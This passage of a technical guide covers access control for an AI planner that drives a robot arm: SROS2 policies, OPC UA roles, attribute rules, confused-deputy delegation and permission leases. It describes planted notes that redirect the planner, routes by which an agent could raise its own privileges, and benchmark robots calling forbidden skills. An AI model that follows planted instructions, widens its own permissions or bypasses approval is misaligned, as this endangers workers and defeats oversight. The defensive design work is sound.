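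2. The engineer creates an enclave for the planner. An enclave is a security identity with its own folder of six files: the certificates of the two authorities, the planner's certificate and private key, a signed governance file with the rules for the whole network, and a signed permissions file.
3. The engineer writes a policy in ROS 2 terms. SROS2 translates it into DDS terms, and the permissions authority signs the result. Any later edit to the file invalidates the signature.
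4. The planner's process starts and loads the six files. It and the gateway then prove their identities to each other by answering a challenge with their private keys.
5. When the planner creates a publisher, a subscription or an action client, the middleware looks for a rule that allows it.

Step 3 needs particular attention because the permissions file that SROS2 generates along with a new enclave lets its nodes publish and subscribe to any topic. The engineer has to replace it with something narrower. In the format that White and Fazzari (2019) specify in *ROS 2 Access Control Policies*, a short policy for the planner could look like this:

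```xml
<policy version="0.2.0">
  <enclaves>
    <enclave path="/cell/planner">
      <profiles>
        <profile ns="/" node="planner">
          <topics subscribe="ALLOW">
            <topic>/gateway/arm_status</topic>
            <topic>/camera/image</topic>
          </topics>
          <topics publish="DENY">
            <topic>/arm/joint_targets</topic>
          </topics>
          <actions call="ALLOW">
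            <action>/gateway/pick</action>
            <action>/gateway/place</action>
          </actions>
        </profile>
      </profiles>
    </enclave>
  </enclaves>
</policy>
```

A working version also needs a few channels that every node uses for parameters and discovery. The planner may call the gateway's two actions but may not call anything on the arm itself. "Call" covers everything an action client does, so a planner that may start a pick may also cancel one.

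*Procedurally Provisioned Access Control for Robotic Systems* (White, Christensen and colleagues, 2018) presents the decision in step 5 as an algorithm. The middleware looks for a grant whose subject name matches the planner's certificate and whose dates are valid. It goes through that grant's rules in order and applies the first one that matches the network domain, the operation and the topic. If no rule matches, it applies the grant's default, which should be DENY.

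If the planner tries to publish on `/arm/joint_targets`, the request matches the denial in the policy and the middleware refuses it. If the planner tries `/arm/speed_limit` instead, no rule matches, so the middleware refuses by default. The default would also block `/arm/joint_targets` without the explicit denial, but the denial protects against later mistakes. If somebody adds a wildcard that lets the planner publish on every topic under `/arm/`, the denial still holds, because in an SROS2 policy a denial overrides any allowance. DDS applies the first rule that matches, so the translation has to put the denials at the top of the list. White and Fazzari also discourage wildcards in general, since a pattern meant for topics can match actions too.

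The middleware checks whether a node may publish on a topic when the node creates the publisher, and doesn't check again for each message. The current ROS 2 tutorial *Setting access controls* gives the example of a node allowed to publish only on the topic "chatter". If the user renames the topic at launch, the node fails to start. The tutorial's permission is valid for ten years, which is far too long for an agent whose job changes every day.

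Two defaults in ROS 2 can leave these permissions unenforced. Its security features are off until someone turns them on. Even then, a process that can't find its security files starts anyway, without protection, unless the strict setting, "Enforce", is on. This second default does little harm in a fully secured cell, because protected nodes don't communicate with unprotected ones, but it can let a group of unprotected nodes work together unnoticed.

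Enclaves are also limited when ROS 2 runs several nodes in one process to save time. *ROS 2 Security Enclaves* (White and Arguedas, 2020) explains that these nodes all share one identity and one set of permissions. They also share memory. If the planner and the gateway ran in the same process, the planner would have the gateway's permissions. They need at least separate processes, and the cell's zones already put them on separate computers.

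ROS 2 assigns permissions directly to enclaves rather than to roles, so it does not strictly implement RBAC. A plant can imitate a role by writing one "task agent" profile and including it in every planner's policy, but it must regenerate and re-sign the permissions files whenever the profile changes.

### Policies copied from a running robot

A robot's software can have dozens of nodes and hundreds of channels, so few people want to write its policy by hand. The idea of learning the policy by demonstration goes back to a security project for the first generation of ROS, presented in *SROS* (White, Christensen and Quigley, 2016). The `generate_policy` command in SROS2 does this by recording which nodes are using which channels in a running system.

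In *SROS2*, Mayoral-Vilches, White and colleagues (2022) applied the method to a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, running standard navigation software. They found that the tool captures topics well but easily misses service calls and action requests, because it records only a single instant. They therefore restarted the robot with access control on, collected the refusals from the log and added the missing permissions until everything worked.

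*Inference of access policies through static analysis* (Zanatta, Caiazza and colleagues, 2025) shows how a generated policy can miss a permission that is rarely needed. In its example, a listening node was modified to publish on a second channel only after receiving the message "Hello world: 100". A policy generated before that message arrived did not include the second channel, so the node failed when it tried to publish there. In a robot cell, a policy generated before any housing had jammed might lack the permission the arm needs to release one, and operators would discover this only during a jam.

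A snapshot can also include too much. If a technician has left running a diagnostic program that publishes joint targets, the tool records this as normal behaviour and the new policy permits it, because the tool has no information about what each node should be doing.

An AI planner also makes the repair method risky. If the planner reads a planted note during a test run and tries to change the speed limit, the refusal appears in the same log as the refusals of legitimate calls. An engineer who approves them all to get the robot working then gives the planner permission to change the speed limit.

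Zanatta and colleagues propose deriving the permissions from the source code instead. Their tool, LiSA4ROS2, works out which channel names a program could use on any path through its code, including paths that a test never reaches. They ran it on 5,936 Python files from public repositories and got meaningful results for 3,406. Many of the other files took their channel names from configuration files, which the tool does not read. It also can't yet analyse C++, the other main language of ROS 2.

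The same difficulty would affect many planners. If the language model outputs the name of the skill to call, that name appears nowhere in the source code, so the analysis cannot rule out any name. A planner's policy should be short, so it makes sense to write it by hand from the role table and use the automatic tools for the rest of the robot's software.

### Tests and overheads

In 2018, White, Christensen and colleagues tested whether the middleware enforced its access policy. They extracted the smallest policy that would let a two-node demonstration run, then had every node attempt every operation on every channel. The middleware blocked some connections that the policy permitted, and a workaround that fixed this for one node also gave it access to channels meant only for the other. This mismatch came from the way an early ROS 2 release named its channels, which the developers were already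 changing, so the fault no longer applies. They also found unnecessary permissions in SROS2's default template. Their test is still worth copying because it covers operations that should fail as well as those that should work.

The SROS2 paper of 2022 did not measure delays, but others have done so.

- *Security and Performance Considerations in ROS 2* (2018) reported that SROS2 almost doubled latency in some cases on a wired network and could cut throughput significantly. A virtual private network (VPN), which encrypts the whole connection, usually performed better.
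- Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity*, averaged a million samples and found that DDS security raised mean latency to 1.55 times the unprotected level. A VPN raised it to 3.06 times, and the two together to 4.19 times.
- *Real-Time Patient Monitoring with Heterogeneous Systems Using DDS-Based Communication* (2026) found that security slowed small messages on a wired link, most noticeably at 32 bytes, because each message carries a fixed cost for encryption and integrity checks.

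The first two disagree about whether a VPN adds less delay than DDS security, so the ratios probably depend on the software versions and network, and a plant should measure its own. In all three cases, most of the delay presumably comes from encryption, since the middleware checks permissions only when a node opens a channel. The delay hardly matters for a planner that takes seconds to choose a skill. It matters more for joint targets, which are small messages (six eight-byte targets take up 48 bytes) and may go out every four milliseconds.

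The tools are still in active use and are no longer limited to DDS. ROS 2 also supports the Zenoh middleware, and ROS Index's *zenoh_security_tools* describes a package, last released in July 2026, that converts SROS2 policies into Zenoh's access rules. Its instructions still create the policy by running `generate_policy` on live nodes, so a Zenoh robot can have the same gaps and excess permissions.

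### Permission to publish a velocity does not limit the velocity

Suppose the plant mounts the arm on a wheeled base. Mobile robots in ROS 2 usually take their speed commands from a topic called `/cmd_vel`. An SROS2 policy can determine which nodes publish there, but it can't limit the speeds they send, because its format has only names and the words ALLOW and DENY. A planner allowed to command 0.1 metres per second is therefore also allowed to command 3 metres per second. Macenski and colleagues describe these policies as defining "who can communicate about what", where "what" means only the topic's name.

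Permissions on skills have the same problem. The planner's permission to call `/gateway/pick` doesn't restrict which object the robot picks up or how hard it grips, because the message specifies both.

One remedy is to give each permitted value its own named skill, such as "pick housing slowly" or "place in fixture 2". This works for a few choices but leads towards role explosion as they multiply. The more general remedy is to relay commands through the gateway. The planner publishes a requested velocity on `/base/velocity_request`, and the gateway's code checks that it is within the allowed range before publishing it on `/cmd_vel`. ROS 2 allows only the gateway to publish on `/cmd_vel`, so the planner cannot bypass the check.

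The gateway has to either reject an excessive value or reduce it, and reducing it can change the robot's path. A base that drives at v metres per second while turning at ω radians per second follows a circle of radius v/ω metres. At 1 metre per second and 0.5 radians per second, the radius is 2 metres. If the gateway halves only the forward speed, the radius falls to 1 metre and the robot turns into space outside the planned path. Halving both values keeps the path the same, but the robot covers half the distance in the same time. Rejecting the command and reporting the reason is usually better for an AI planner, which can then make a new plan. The check is ordinary software, so it doesn't replace a safety-rated limit.

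### Roles in OPC UA and in robot controllers

Factory machines often communicate through OPC UA, a standard for reading data from equipment and sending it commands. In OPC UA, a "node" is a single item on a machine, such as a temperature reading or a method that starts a job. The machine, or a computer that communicates on its behalf, acts as the server, and a planner would connect as a client.

According to the OPC Foundation's *4.12 Roles*, an OPC UA server grants roles when a session opens, based on the user, the client application, the security mode or the type of connection. An integrator could, for instance, grant a "task agent" role only to a client that presents the planner's certificate over an encrypted connection. This is close to the formal model of RBAC, except that the server, not the user, chooses which roles are active.

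The standard also suggests permissions for some common roles. In the OPC Foundation's *4.9.2 Well Known Roles*, an observer can read live and historical data, and an operator can also "write some live data and call some Methods". Whoever configures the machine still has to make the important decision of which data and Methods to allow. *OPC UA Well-Known Roles*, by the software supplier OPC Labs, criticises the suggestions as imprecise because they don't define terms such as "live data". As with the predefined roles in the power industry, an AI agent needs a narrower role that the plant defines itself.

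For that role, permissions on methods are better than permissions on variables. Permission to write a speed variable does not limit the speed to a range, so the velocity problem recurs at register level. A method such as "start job" can run code that checks its arguments.

However, a server may implement all, part or none of the role model. Prosys OPC, another supplier, points out that each server also makes its own checks. A plant with forty machines therefore has to keep forty configurations consistent. The OPC Foundation's *OPC 10000-18* (2025), the current text of the role model, includes methods for adding roles and assigning identities to them. Calling those methods can change who has access, so the planner must not have permission to call them.

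Industrial robot controllers usually have their own, simpler scheme, with a password or key for each access level. The names differ between manufacturers, but typically an operator can select and start programs, a programmer can also edit them, and an administrator can also change the configuration. These levels suit people using the hand-held teaching unit, where each higher level needs all the permissions below it. They work badly for a planner because the operator level may let it start any program on the controller, including one for a different product, and the next level up would let it write new ones. An integrator should also check whether the levels apply to commands that arrive over the network or only to the buttons on the teaching unit.

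Some controllers allow finer permissions. *No access for unauthorized users*, from the industrial controller maker B&R, describes roles that can hide individual data items from a group of users. The program running on the controller can also add users and assign passwords during operation. This is convenient when a new shift starts, but it means an agent with permission to edit the program might be able to create an account for itself.

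### Skills that declare their own permissions

*AEROS* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) packages a robot's skills into installable modules. Each module has a manifest that declares the sensors, actuators, communication channels and computing resources it uses, much as a phone app lists the permissions it needs. A separate runtime checks each requested action against the plant's policy and either passes it on or blocks it. Declaring a resource therefore doesn't grant access to it, and the same module can have different permissions in two plants without any change to its code.

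Before running a skill, the runtime checks whether an operator has overridden the permission, whether the module declared it, and whether the skill's risk level and actuators are acceptable. Qin and colleagues tested these checks in simulation with a seven-joint arm. They sent 18 types of request, including invalid ones such as using a blocked knife or running one module's skill under another module's permissions. Over 100 rounds, or 1,800 checks, the runtime blocked every invalid request and accepted every valid one. Each check took less than 0.01 milliseconds.

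The paper itself notes that this result follows from the rules by construction. Repeating a fixed check 100 times adds little, so the experiment is better read as 18 passed test cases. It shows that the rules were implemented correctly and that checking every skill takes almost no time. The planner was also a fixed program, so the experiment provides little evidence of how a language model would behave after a refusal, for example whether it would look for another permitted skill with the same effect.

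The cell should not let its agent install new modules while the robot is running, as AEROS does. In the AEROS tests, the agent planned with the new skills immediately. The runtime still applies its policy to those skills, but the agent helps expand what it can request. In the cell, only a setup technician can install skills, and a new skill should stay unavailable to the planner until the access administrator adds it to the task agent role.

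### The permission table for the cell's agent

The table below extends the task agent role with objects, regions, numeric ranges and explicit denials. The numbers are examples, and a real plant would set its own based on its risk assessment.

| Operation | Object | Region | Numeric range | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Arm status, camera images | Whole cell | None | Allow |
| Pick | Pump housings | Tray | Speed up to 200 mm/s; grip force 20–40 N | Allow |
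| Place | The housing in the gripper | Fixtures 1 and 2 | Speed up to 200 mm/s; release at most 5 mm above the fixture | Allow |
| Request a stop | Arm | Anywhere | None | Allow |
| Pick or place | Any object | Bench | Any | Deny |
| Send directly | Joint targets, velocities, register values | Anywhere | Any | Deny |
| Change | Taught positions, skills, modules | Anywhere | Any | Deny |
| Change | Speed, force and workspace limits | Anywhere | Any | Deny |
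| Approve or override | Any job or refusal | Anywhere | Any | Deny |
| Change | Roles, permissions, accounts, keys and logs, including its own | Anywhere | Any | Deny |

ROS 2 or OPC UA can enforce permissions on operations, but the gateway has to check the objects, regions and ranges, because those are values inside the message. The role allows both fixtures because the planner will need each of them on some days. The approved mission should restrict the planner to fixture 2 for today's batch.

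The last row takes the most work because an agent can change its permissions without opening the permissions file. If the planner's computer holds the private key of the permissions authority, the planner could sign a new file for itself. White and Arguedas advise removing the keystore's private folder before copying the keystore to a robot, and the same applies to the planner's computer. The other enclaves' folders should also be removed. A ROS 2 environment variable sets which enclave a process loads, so a planner that can run shell commands could start a new process under the gateway's identity if the gateway's files were on the same disk.

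## Choosing a role for a learned system

The permission table limits what the task agent role can do, but the plant still has to decide whether the planner should hold that role, whom it may act for in that role, and what happens when somebody replaces the planner's model. These decisions are fairly easy when the role holder is a person, because a role usually copies an existing job.

### What a job role takes for granted

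Ferraiolo and Kuhn tie roles to "duties, responsibilities, and qualifications". When the plant makes Omar an operator, it knows what the job involves, has checked his training and can hold him responsible for mistakes. The role only records these facts. The plant can be less sure of all three when it assigns a role to a general-purpose agent.

Role-based access control assumes that duties are stable. *Adding Attributes to Role-Based Access Control* (Kuhn, Coyne and Weil, 2010) states that a role's permissions change slowly, while people join, leave and change roles quickly. The planner reverses this pattern, because it may stay in the cell for months while a single instruction can change its work from loading housings to sorting scrap.

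Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, point out that the permissions an agent needs for a task depend on the plan it chooses. To clear a jammed housing, the agent could ask a person to remove it, open the gripper and try again, or push harder. Only the last needs a higher force limit. If A(π) is the set of permissions that plan π needs and G is the set already granted, Zhou and Zhang want the agent to look for an adequate plan with A(π) ⊆ G, and to request more permissions only if it finds none. Otherwise, a plant could grant only the permissions a plan needs and still grant too many, because another plan would have worked with fewer.

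If Omar passes his test on Friday, the plant can reasonably expect similar work from him on Monday. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Cyber Security Centre and five agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, notes that an agent may act differently on prompts that appear identical. It may also change its behaviour during an evaluation. An agent's good test result is still useful evidence, but it supports a narrower conclusion than a person's certificate does.

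Human organisations also rely partly on accountability to prevent misuse of permissions. Many employees could misuse theirs and don't, partly because they would lose their jobs. An agent has no such fear, so the access-control system has to prevent the misuse that the threat of dismissal would discourage in an employee. Somebody must also answer for the agent. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) argues that every consequential action should be traceable to a human. In the cell, the assignment record should therefore name an owner for the planner, and each job should name the person who requested it.

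For these reasons, an agent should usually have a narrower role than a person who does the same work.

### 864 roles or one rule

If an engineer relied on roles alone to handle the planner's changing work, the result would be role explosion. Suppose a larger cell has 12 skills, 6 zones, 4 speed tiers and 3 operating modes (production, setup and maintenance). One role per combination gives

12 × 6 × 4 × 3 = 864 roles.

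A seventh zone would add 144 more, and a thirteenth skill would add 72. The gateway would also have to switch the planner's active role almost every time the arm did something new.

One rule over the four attributes can replace the whole list. It allows a request if the current job includes the skill and the zone, the cell is in production mode, and the speed tier is no higher than the zone's maximum. The engineer only needs to maintain a short list of maximum speeds.

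This works because the permitted combinations follow a pattern. Kuhn and colleagues note that n yes-or-no attributes can require up to 2ⁿ roles or up to 2ⁿ attribute rules. If Bram approved 400 of the 864 combinations for 400 unrelated reasons, the list of rules would be nearly as long as the list of roles.

Kuhn and colleagues recommend combining roles with attribute rules. In their example, four of ten yes-or-no attributes rarely change and six change often. Basing roles on the four stable attributes and rules on the other six requires at most 16 roles and 64 rules, instead of 1,024 of either. The larger cell could similarly base its roles on skills and use rules for zone, speed and mode. It would need at most 12 roles, and probably far fewer, since one role can include several skills.

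They also describe a version in which the rules can only remove permissions that a role has granted, so the role table still shows the maximum permissions each user can have. With attribute rules alone, a reviewer may have to run a large set of rules in the same order as the system to determine that maximum.

Attribute rules also depend on correct attributes. Surapani and colleagues warn that if the system has no trusted source for them, it will either refuse too much or rely on attributes "produced by the very model it governs". In the cell, a keyed switch can supply the mode, and the joint sensors can supply the zone. But the label "pump housing" may come from the planner's own reading of the camera image. If the planner labels somebody's phone as a housing, the rule will allow the arm to pick it up. The gateway should get that label from a separate detector, or check that the object is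 in a tray slot that only fits housings.

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) applies attribute rules to software agents. A language model proposes labels for each tool, and people check them. The rules don't use the values an agent passes to a tool, because an attacker may have manipulated them. A robot gateway has to use these values, since they include the target position and the grip force. However, it can check many of them against fixed ranges and independent measurements.

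A language model could reasonably draft the rules for a new job, as long as a person approves them and the gateway then keeps them fixed. *MetaPermit* (2026) notes that fixed policies don't scale well to open-ended tasks, while policies that a model writes at run time can differ between similar tasks. With run-time policies, Omar could request the same job on Monday and Tuesday and get different permissions.

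### Whose permissions count

The planner works for whoever gave it the job, so the gateway has to consider that person's permissions as well as the planner's. The safe rule is that a request can use at most the permissions they share:

perms(request) ⊆ perms(user's session) ∩ perms(planner's session)

The cell's role table has to list the skills each person may request, because "give the planner work" is too vague. Suppose operators may request "pick" and "place", and the plant adds a "recalibrate gripper" skill that it permits for setup technicians and the planner but not for operators. If Omar asks the planner to place a housing, the gateway accepts because both have the permission. If he asks it to recalibrate the gripper, the gateway refuses because he lacks the permission. If Ines asks it to teach the arm a new position, the gateway refuses because the planner lacks the permission, even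 though she has it. Her permissions should come only from the roles active in her session.

Without the intersection, Omar could recalibrate the gripper by asking the planner to do it. Security researchers would call the planner a confused deputy, meaning a program that has more authority than its requester and misuses it on the requester's behalf. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines this failure using a set R of permitted pairs. The failure occurs when an action reaches a target for which (user, target) ∉ R but (agent, target) ∈ R.

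The Australian Cyber Security Centre gives the example of an agent that installs software patches and can write to any file. An insider asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The insider has no right to delete logs, but the agent does, so it deletes them. Language models are especially prone to this because, according to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), developers generally don't train them to question the authority of whoever prompts them.

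The problem is harder to detect when agents pass requests to one another. A stock-keeping agent with no permission to move the arm could ask the planner to move it, and the gateway would receive what looks like a normal request from the planner. *DelegateGuard* (2026) traces such failures to delegation that doesn't narrow permissions, so a subtask gets more authority than it needs and keeps it too long. Each request should therefore identify every agent in the chain and the person who started the job, and the intersection of permissions should include all of them.

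Delegation can also break numerical limits. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent that may buy one item and delegates to two helpers, each of which may also buy one. Each helper obeys its own limit, but together they buy two items. If a job allows 12 housings and the planner splits it between two helpers, the gateway must count both helpers' housings against the job's limit instead of allowing each helper 12.

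The arm can still move under the intersection, even though neither Omar nor the planner may send joint targets, because the code of the "pick" skill sends them. The skill is also a deputy with more authority than its requester, but engineers can read its code, test it and limit the parameters it accepts, so it is reasonable to give it a permission that the planner should never have.

A planted note can still get past the intersection if both parties are allowed to do what it says. Omar and the planner are both allowed to place housings in fixture 1, so a note that redirects today's batch there passes the check. Surapani and colleagues also treat this as a kind of confused deputy, in which untrusted text gains the user's authority. To catch such a note, the gateway needs a record of what Omar asked for, which a mission provides.

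### Which identity holds the role

Before assigning the task agent role, the plant has to decide which user to enter in the user assignment (UA). "The planner" could mean a model, a particular version of it, the robot it controls, or a single session.

A role assigned to a model's name stays in place after every update, including one that changes how the model behaves. Assigning the role to a specific version avoids this, but that version would keep the role even if it ran in another cell with a different prompt and more tools. If the role is assigned to the robot, any program on the robot's computer may inherit it. Assigning the role to a session is the narrowest choice, but the gateway still needs a lasting identity to decide which roles a new session may activate.

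Surapani and colleagues recommend recording an agent's name, the running copy of the agent, its operator, the person or process that authorised it, its tools, the scope of its authority and the period of validity. When an organisation registers an agent, it should also record details such as the model, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the agent's memory.

For the cell, it makes sense to assign the role to one deployment, meaning a specific model version with a specific prompt and set of tools in that cell, and to activate the role one session at a time. The plant can compute a digital fingerprint of the deployment's parts and use it as part of the user's identity. If any part changes, the new fingerprint matches no entry in UA, so the gateway refuses the planner's requests until somebody reviews the assignment, even if no one has removed the old role.

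An update to the planner needs review even though the gateway enforces the same limits on every version, because the planner has a lot of freedom within those limits. The plant presumably chose them partly because it had seen the old version behave sensibly. If the old version stopped after two failed picks, for instance, the new one might retry fifty times.

Tools and skills need the same treatment. Surapani and colleagues say that adding a tool or changing its description should trigger a new approval. Zhou and Zhang point out that a tool's effects can also change while its name and arguments stay the same. If an updated "pick" approached the tray from the side instead of from above, the arm might sweep across the bench, even though the permission table had not changed.

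The review can be short. The plant could rerun a fixed set of permitted and forbidden requests in simulation and restore the role if the results are acceptable. If a supplier updates its model every week, even this becomes a burden, so the plant has good reason to buy a model whose version it can hold fixed.

Proving which version is running can be difficult. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends attestation, in which an agent proves cryptographically that it runs the expected, unmodified code. This is practical for software on the plant's own computers. If the model runs on a supplier's servers, the plant may have to trust the supplier's claim about which version is running. Attestation can show that the software hasn't changed, but not that it behaves well.

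### Tests of forbidden skills and upgrades

In *EmbodiedGovBench*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), who also developed AEROS, tested what happens when a robot's permissions, skills or surroundings change during a task. They ran 125 scenarios in simulated homes, 25 for each of five problems: restricted skills, degraded sensors or other changes in running conditions, failed actions, upgrades and human intervention. A policy table marks each skill as allowed, forbidden or subject to review in each type of room. A robot can complete its task and still fail the permission test. In one example, a robot can't find a mug, so it opens a cabinet without the required supervisor's approval, finds the mug and delivers it.

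The study compared four planners. The first imitates SayCan, an earlier system that chooses actions by how feasible they seem for the robot. The second considers only whether the task will succeed. The third writes code that combines the robot's skills. The fourth is the second planner with an added filter that checks permissions and versions.

| Planner | Share of skill calls without authorisation | Upgrades detected | Permission violations after upgrades | Tasks completed, all scenarios |
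|---|---|---|---|---|
| SayCan-style | 4.7% | 68% | 28% | 89.6% |
| Task-only | 34.1% | 40% | 50% | 89.6% |
| Code-writing | 34.1% | 40% | 46.7% | 88.0% |
| Task-only with filter | 0% | 100% | 0% | 69.6% |

The three planners without a filter completed almost the same number of tasks, but one made far fewer unauthorised calls. This is the strongest argument for testing permissions separately from task completion.

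The filtered planner's filter presumably applies the same policy table that the scoring uses, so its zeros mainly show that the filter worked as designed. The SayCan-style planner's low rate follows from Qin and colleagues' assumption that skills outside its training should get low feasibility scores, because these skills often happened to be the restricted ones. A robot with plenty of practice at opening cabinets would not have this accidental protection.

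The planner's overall task completion rate was 20 percentage points lower with the filter than without it. In the upgrade scenarios, the filtered planner detected every change and violated no permissions, but scored only 0.32 out of 1 for adapting its plan to the new permissions. Plant operators who review roles after each update should expect some interrupted work, and would do well to install updates between batches.

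All four planners were simulated, and the language model was a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, so the percentages do not estimate how current robots behave. The benchmark also defines a measure of portability, meaning whether a policy valid in one setting remains valid in another. The experiment did not test portability, so it provides no evidence on whether the task agent role from one cell would suit another.

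### When motion has no name

A vision-language-action model (VLA) turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot motion. It might output six joint targets and a gripper position, then seven more numbers a fraction of a second later.

The only operation in the VLA's output is "set targets" and the only object is the arm, so an RBAC role can allow all of the motion or none of it. The teller and supervisor described by Ferraiolo and Kuhn ran different transactions, but a VLA runs the same program whether it is lifting a housing or knocking a mug off the bench. The two motions may look identical for the first half second.

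The plant can still set a boundary in several other places.

| Boundary | What a rule can permit | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to the VLA | A sentence from a fixed list | Motion that doesn't match the sentence |
| Start of a run | This model, on this arm, for 20 seconds | Anything the model does in those 20 seconds |
| Second model that labels motion | Motion that looks like picking | Wrong labels, or labels that arrive too late |
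| Joint targets | Positions and speeds within a range | Gentle handling of the wrong object |
| The workplace | Only the tools and objects within reach | Misuse of those tools and objects |

Surapani and colleagues describe the same trade-off for software agents. Moving a check away from the model and closer to the resource makes it harder to bypass, but leaves it with less information about the task and the reason for the request.

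Since no single boundary is enough, a sensible design puts the VLA inside a skill. The gateway offers "pick housing" as a named operation, so the role table again has an operation to permit. When the planner requests it, the skill gives the VLA a fixed sentence that the planner can't change, lets it run for a set time and passes its output through a separate filter that enforces the region and speed limits.

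The role check covers the named instruction, such as "pick", but the robot's motion may not match it. If a vision-language-action (VLA) model picks up a screwdriver instead of a housing, the check still passes. An engineer can read a conventional skill's code to see what "pick" will do, but the plant has to rely on tests for a VLA. Even after testing, a note in the camera's view may mislead the model.

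Qin and colleagues suggest wrapping VLAs such as RT-2 and π₀ in an external policy checker and logger so that their benchmark can test these models for unauthorised actions, but they did not try this. It is still unclear how reliably such a checker could recognise an action such as "open the cabinet" from a stream of joint targets.

A role in the prompt is not one of the boundaries in the table, because the gateway would accept the same commands if an engineer deleted that role. Surapani and colleagues give three reasons why a prompt can't replace an external check: compliance is only probable, nobody can verify it against every possible attack, and the prompt leaves no record of a decision. Training models to prioritise their developers' instructions is still worth doing because it reduces the number of bad requests.

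### What the allied agencies recommend

CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced the joint guidance on agentic AI on 1 May. Under the guidance, organisations should never give an agent broad or unrestricted access, and should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. The agencies wrote it for IT systems and refer readers to separate principles on governing AI in operational technology. Taken literally, the guidance would probably exclude an agent that moves a robot arm within reach of people, unless other protections made the remaining risk low.

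Several of its recommendations apply directly to roles:

- Each agent has its own identity and keys, and a registry links that identity to its authorised roles. Systems refuse any agent or key that is not in the registry.
- Agents cannot change their own privileges. They also cannot start an unapproved delegation without an expiry time and a recorded chain of grants.
- High-impact actions require credentials that the system issues only when the agent needs them.
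- A central component checks identity and authorisation again for every request.

The last recommendation addresses systems that check permissions only at start-up, where an attacker can exploit an "allow" decision that is no longer valid. In one of the guidance's scenarios, an attacker takes over a scheduling component, and the customer-support agent that uses it keeps using stored decisions to reach account functions. ROS 2 has a similar weakness because it checks permissions only once per channel, so the cell's gateway should check every skill request.

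The agencies also suggest separating duties into roles such as "Orchestrator", "Reader" and "Actuator". In the cell, the planner would be the Orchestrator, and the gateway and the skills would be the Actuator. The Reader could be a model that views the camera images but cannot request skills. It would send the planner a list of object types and coordinates. A note taped to the tray would then have little chance of reaching the planner as an instruction, provided the list has no free-text field in which the Reader could repeat the note's wording.

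The guidance contains no measurements and its scenarios are invented, so it is better evidence of what security agencies in five countries consider prudent than of how much each precaution helps.

### Elastic least privilege

If a fixed role covers everything the planner might need this month, an attacker can plant a note that exploits permissions today's job doesn't use. A role limited to today's job forces the planner to keep asking for more permissions. In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) propose letting permissions expand briefly, with a penalty for doing so. They designed the scheme for software agents.

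An agent permanently holds a small baseline of permissions. Its owner defines an envelope, the largest set it may ever obtain, and the organisation sets a ceiling on dangerous combinations. A component called the issuer grants each extra permission as a lease, which expires. While the lease lasts, it uses up units from the agent's budget, which slowly refills. If the budget reaches zero, the issuer withdraws all the extra permissions.

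The cost per minute is

ρ = s × Σ (h × w),

where the sum covers every extra permission that the agent holds. The weight w reflects the permission's power, for example 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The factor h starts at 1 and rises when the agent has made many recent requests. The multiplier s rises as the session approaches a forbidden combination. In the paper's example, an agent must not combine untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to change or send things outside. With one of these, s is 1.5, and with two it is 3. The issuer refuses the third at any price. Properties persist for the whole session, because an agent that has read a secret still has it in its context after losing access to the file.

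Parkinson and colleagues give the example of a coding assistant with a budget of 600 units that refills at 5 per minute. To fix a public project, it can read the code for 1.5 units per minute, or read and write for 12. An agent that reads first, then requests write access and returns it after six minutes, uses 93 units over 20 minutes, compared with 240 if it holds both permissions the whole time.

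In their attack example, a planted instruction makes the agent collect private code, one project at a time. The cost rises from 3.5 to 49.3 units per minute, and the agent can't afford a ninth project. The ceiling blocks its attempts to publish what it has read. These figures come from a short simulation with parameters the authors chose to make the behaviour visible, so they illustrate the scheme but don't show that it works in practice.

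The scheme does guarantee a limit on total exposure, whatever the planner does. If e is the combined weight of the extra permissions at a given moment, then over any period

∫ e dt ≤ starting budget + refill + top-ups approved by the owner.

With a full budget and no top-ups, the limit for one hour is 600 + 5 × 60 = 900 weight-minutes, enough to hold five write permissions for the whole hour. This limit holds only if every route to a resource passes through the issuer. In the cell, an open programming port on the arm's controller would provide a route around it.

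The main untested idea is that planners will choose less powerful options if they can see the costs. Planners may instead ignore the costs, or save units by doing the job badly. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test in which 6 of 11 agents chose a more privileged tool than necessary in over 30% of cases, so there is room for improvement. They propose comparing agents that see no costs, agents prompted to prefer low privilege, agents that see costs but have no enforced budget, and agents that see costs and have an enforced budget. Nobody has built the issuer or calibrated the weights. An attacker could also plant an instruction that drains the budget and stops legitimate work.

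A robot would need further changes, because the budget limits how long an agent holds a permission, but an arm can injure someone within a second of the agent receiving it. Parkinson and colleagues make a similar point about leaked data, and advise putting irreversible actions under the ceiling or requiring approval for each use. For the cell, leases therefore suit camera feeds and diagnostic functions better than motion. If the plant used them for motion, the budget could run out while the arm was holding a casting over the bench.

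## Checking each command against an approved task

The role sets the limits of the planner's authority for months at a time. A mission narrows those limits for one batch, so a note that redirects today's housings to fixture 1 fails even though the role permits both fixtures.

*Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) recommends the same combination for software agents. In its design, each step of a plan specifies a role and the tools it needs. An agent with the role DataReader can never write files or send messages, even if a faulty plan includes those actions. Within its role, an agent has only the tools for the current step, so an agent adding up costs cannot use the email tool until the plan reaches the email step. The paper argues for this design without measurements. At the time, agent frameworks such as CrewAI offered tools per task but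 not roles.

Another recommended defense is to fix the whole plan before the agent reads any outside data, so that a planted instruction cannot add a step. But the instruction can still corrupt the data that passes between steps. If a step in the plan is "place the housing in the free fixture" and the planner uses a camera image to identify the free fixture, a planted note in the image can make it choose the wrong one without changing the plan. The gateway therefore has to check each command's parameters as well as its name.

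### What the operator signs

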